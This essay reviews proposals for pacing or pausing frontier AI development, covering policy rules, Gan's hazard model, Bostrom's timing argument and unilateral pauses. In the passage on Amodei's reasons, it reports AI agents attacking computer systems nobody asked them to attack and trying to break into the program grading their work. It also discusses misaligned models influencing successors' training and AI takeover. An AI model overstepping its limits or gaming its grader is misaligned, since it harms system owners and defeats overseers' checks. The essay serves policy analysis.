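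Removing dangerous knowledge from a model may work better for biology than for hacking. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data of small models. Retraining the filtered models on such text for 10,000 steps did not restore the missing knowledge, and filtering did not harm their other abilities. The models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a prompt. Much of what a novice needs in biology is factual information that a model must get from text. Hacking depends more on programming skill, and no company that sells a coding model would remove that skill.

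### The case for pacing

Both of these measures hold back one dangerous skill, whereas pacing slows the growth of AI capability as a whole. A pause is the extreme form of pacing. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith treats this restraint as one of the things safe development depends on, along with progress in safety research and good evaluation of risk. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

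In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and in September he called for slowing down immediately.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI has advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

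He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave alignment researchers an extra year or two.

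Amodei supports this claim about how much researchers would learn with examples rather than a measurement. The freed resources also have to go to protective work, and the think tank IFP proposes making this part of the rule. A regulator would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed the threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff towards safety research, societal resilience or wider use of existing AI.

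The most detailed options come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026.

| Rule | Example | What auditors must check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That nobody trains or improves a frontier model | Companies can store up data and ideas for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How each company uses its chips | Most of the delay comes early, when the risk is lower |
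| Older models for AI research | Only models trained at least nine months ago | Which models do AI research | Assistance with research is hard to define |
| Limit on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it | Assessors may be wrong or under pressure |

Because safety and capability research are hard to tell apart, the second rule would require companies to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share. A company that secretly used that share for capability research would pay for all the computing, and its rivals would get the results too.

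The group prefers the fourth rule in principle, because it rewards a company for being safer, not just slower. For example, a company could stay below the limit by using a less efficient model whose reasoning people can follow. The group admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk to permit, and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

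### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Gan asks whether a regulator can guarantee limits on both danger and delay. His risk ceiling caps the monthly hazard of catastrophe, which in this model means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Under his deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than twelve months later than it would at full speed, with the twelve months representing the time a rival country would need to catch up.

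Capability and safety research draw on the same computing power, which doubles every six months. In the model,

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard) · e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard from the current model and from every later one.

The scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Without safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling on this hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The hazard must fall by a factor of 57, or 5.8 halvings.

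Even if all computing power goes to safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, so 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months. Because of diminishing returns, using twenty times the usual share of computing power makes the research less than three times as fast. The deadline leaves 30 months, 18 for ordinary development and 12 for delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed (17.2 divided by 30), no policy could keep both promises.

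That minimum leaves no computing power for building the final model, so a workable plan needs higher productivity. Gan's plan puts all computing power into safety research for the first year. After that, the company has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat its original development path with an eighth of its total instead of half and keep the rest on safety research. This plan keeps both promises if the regulator can rule out any productivity below 0.69 times the assumed level, which Gan calls the productivity bound. At exactly that productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario.

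The reduction comes from the safety knowledge the plan builds up. The ceiling alone would still allow a 77% probability of catastrophe, because a hazard that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to about 1.48. Under Gan's plan, the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end.

Customers would receive no AI services from these companies until month 30. Gan estimates that this would lose 13% of the value of services over five years, including all of the value from the first two. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed level, a cheaper plan would need only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, cost 4.1% of five-year value, and leave the same 8% risk. Better evidence about safety research would therefore save a lot of money. The model also assumes that computing power keeps doubling while customers get nothing, and does not account for who would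 pay for the chips.

### Where the numbers come from

The 75%, the 18 months and the year's lead over a rival are all judgements that the AI Futures Project offered as examples. Gan cites much lower estimates, including a 25% chance of an AI takeover this century from a group of forecasters and medians of 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. A lower figure would not change the productivity his plan needs, because he would lower the ceiling in proportion.

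Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, so Gan estimates it from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that a good system of risk limits could reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. He treats that system as a twelve-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to achieve that reduction. By this estimate, a month of research at the usual share of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

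This step probably credits research with too much of the benefit. The AI Futures Project expects its risk limits to work partly by making companies withdraw misaligned models and choose safer designs, neither of which requires a discovery. If half of the benefit came from these measures, safety research would be much less productive than Gan assumes, and both promises might be impossible to keep. The 8% is therefore best read as the result of an optimistic guess about safety research and a pessimistic guess about AI.

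Gan's plan also relies on early lessons applying to later models. If half of those lessons became useless as capability rose, safety research would have to be more productive than he assumes for the plan to work, even if he counted only state risk. Amodei's comparison with bacteria is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

### When a pause helps most

A pause has a benefit and a cost, and Gan compares them with a simple formula. Let A be the total hazard still to come, m the safety knowledge gained in a month, and w the monthly hazard of leaving the current model in use. A short pause lowers total risk when

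m · A > w.

At the start of the scenario, a month's pause with the usual amount of safety research removes about 0.12 from the total hazard and adds only 0.002. Near the end, there is little hazard left to prevent and the current model is already dangerous, so from about month 16 such a pause does more harm than good.

If stronger models make safety research more productive, delaying a pause can reduce risk more than starting it immediately. Suppose productivity triples over the 18 months and half of any early knowledge fades. The best time to begin a twelve-month pause is then just after month 9, which gives a 27% probability of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. The advantage is small, and a company that waits may already have exceeded the monthly ceiling by the time it pauses.

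When safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can only prolong existing dangers. In Gan's scenario, minimum shares of computing power would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule that delayed research by restricting it to older models would raise it by 16.8 points. A twelve-month pause at the start would still lower the probability by 4.7 points, because the company would have more chips afterwards and would pass through the dangerous levels faster. This benefit disappears if very fast development is itself more dangerous, as people who worry about unused computing power expect.

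Delay also harms people outside AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

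A simplified calculation shows why. About 0.7% of the people now alive die each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths. A year's delay then benefits existing people only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe, P, by more than 0.7% × (1 − P). If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting benefits them until P has fallen to about 6.5%. If it removes only a hundredth, waiting benefits them only while P is above 41%. At the productivity Gan assumes, research would remove nearly two thirds of the remaining risk in a year, and waiting would be worthwhile until the risk was about 1%. Much of the disagreement about delay is therefore about how productive safety research is.

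In many of the cases Bostrom models, the best strategy is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his summary of this strategy, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would spend the pause studying the system with its help. Recognising the right moment and stopping there is difficult. In Gan's scenario, half of the capability gain comes in the last three months, so a decision that took three months could come after the danger had arrived.

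Bostrom's result does not show what would minimise the risk of extinction. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set that question aside and that other factors matter too. Counting future generations would favour longer delays, because they would lose far more from a catastrophe than from a wait of a few years. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the paper supports acceleration, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

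### Slowing down when rivals may not

Leading companies and countries will hesitate to pause if their rivals can overtake them. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a joint slowdown as an extremely complex form of arms control. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But The Decoder reports that the company has doubts about verification. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever carried on in secret could take the lead. Nuclear treaty verification took decades to develop.

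The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down for a while even if China did not. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. A slower pace might lengthen the lead if American companies used the time to protect their models from theft. The group still prefers an agreement between the two countries, which might provide years of extra time, and proposes one in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research while the industry builds safeguards.

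The writer Scott Alexander has defended a different plan, in which the more careful companies race ahead and then use their lead to make a powerful system safe. Like Bostrom's late pause, this gives safety researchers the strongest models to work with. Buterin (writing as vitalik, 2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that the plan amounts to an openly aggressive race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side build the dangerous system first. The plan also depends on a lead that may last only a few months, and on the leader stopping when commercial pressure is strongest.

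Anthropic's first attempt to slow itself down shows how strong that pressure is. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed laws to limit how fast AI improves itself. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait. It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the delay had let the company move staff to security and monitoring.

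In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six more generations of models led to a loss of control, a 14-day wait for each would postpone it by only 84 days. Even that is an overestimate, as he acknowledges, because it assumes that all progress stops during the wait. The company can keep using its previous model. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last, a 14-day wait delays progress by less than five days, and six such waits delay it by 28 days. Six 90-day waits would delay it by six months.

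The 14-day wait may be more useful as time for testing. A misaligned model could influence its successor's training, and two weeks of tests before it can do so are better than none. For alignment research, though, the six-week postponement probably matters more than the 14-day wait, as long as the people and chips it frees go to safety work.

A company could also stop capability research alone and invite others to follow. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues for a conditional version, in which the company would move its staff to alignment and products, then resume training if its rivals did not pause too. This condition limits how far the company could fall behind, and the pause could begin without a treaty. The plan is weakest at the decision to resume, because rivals would have a reason to make vague promises and the company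 would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether they were slowing down. Irving concedes that companies rarely act on evidence of that kind.
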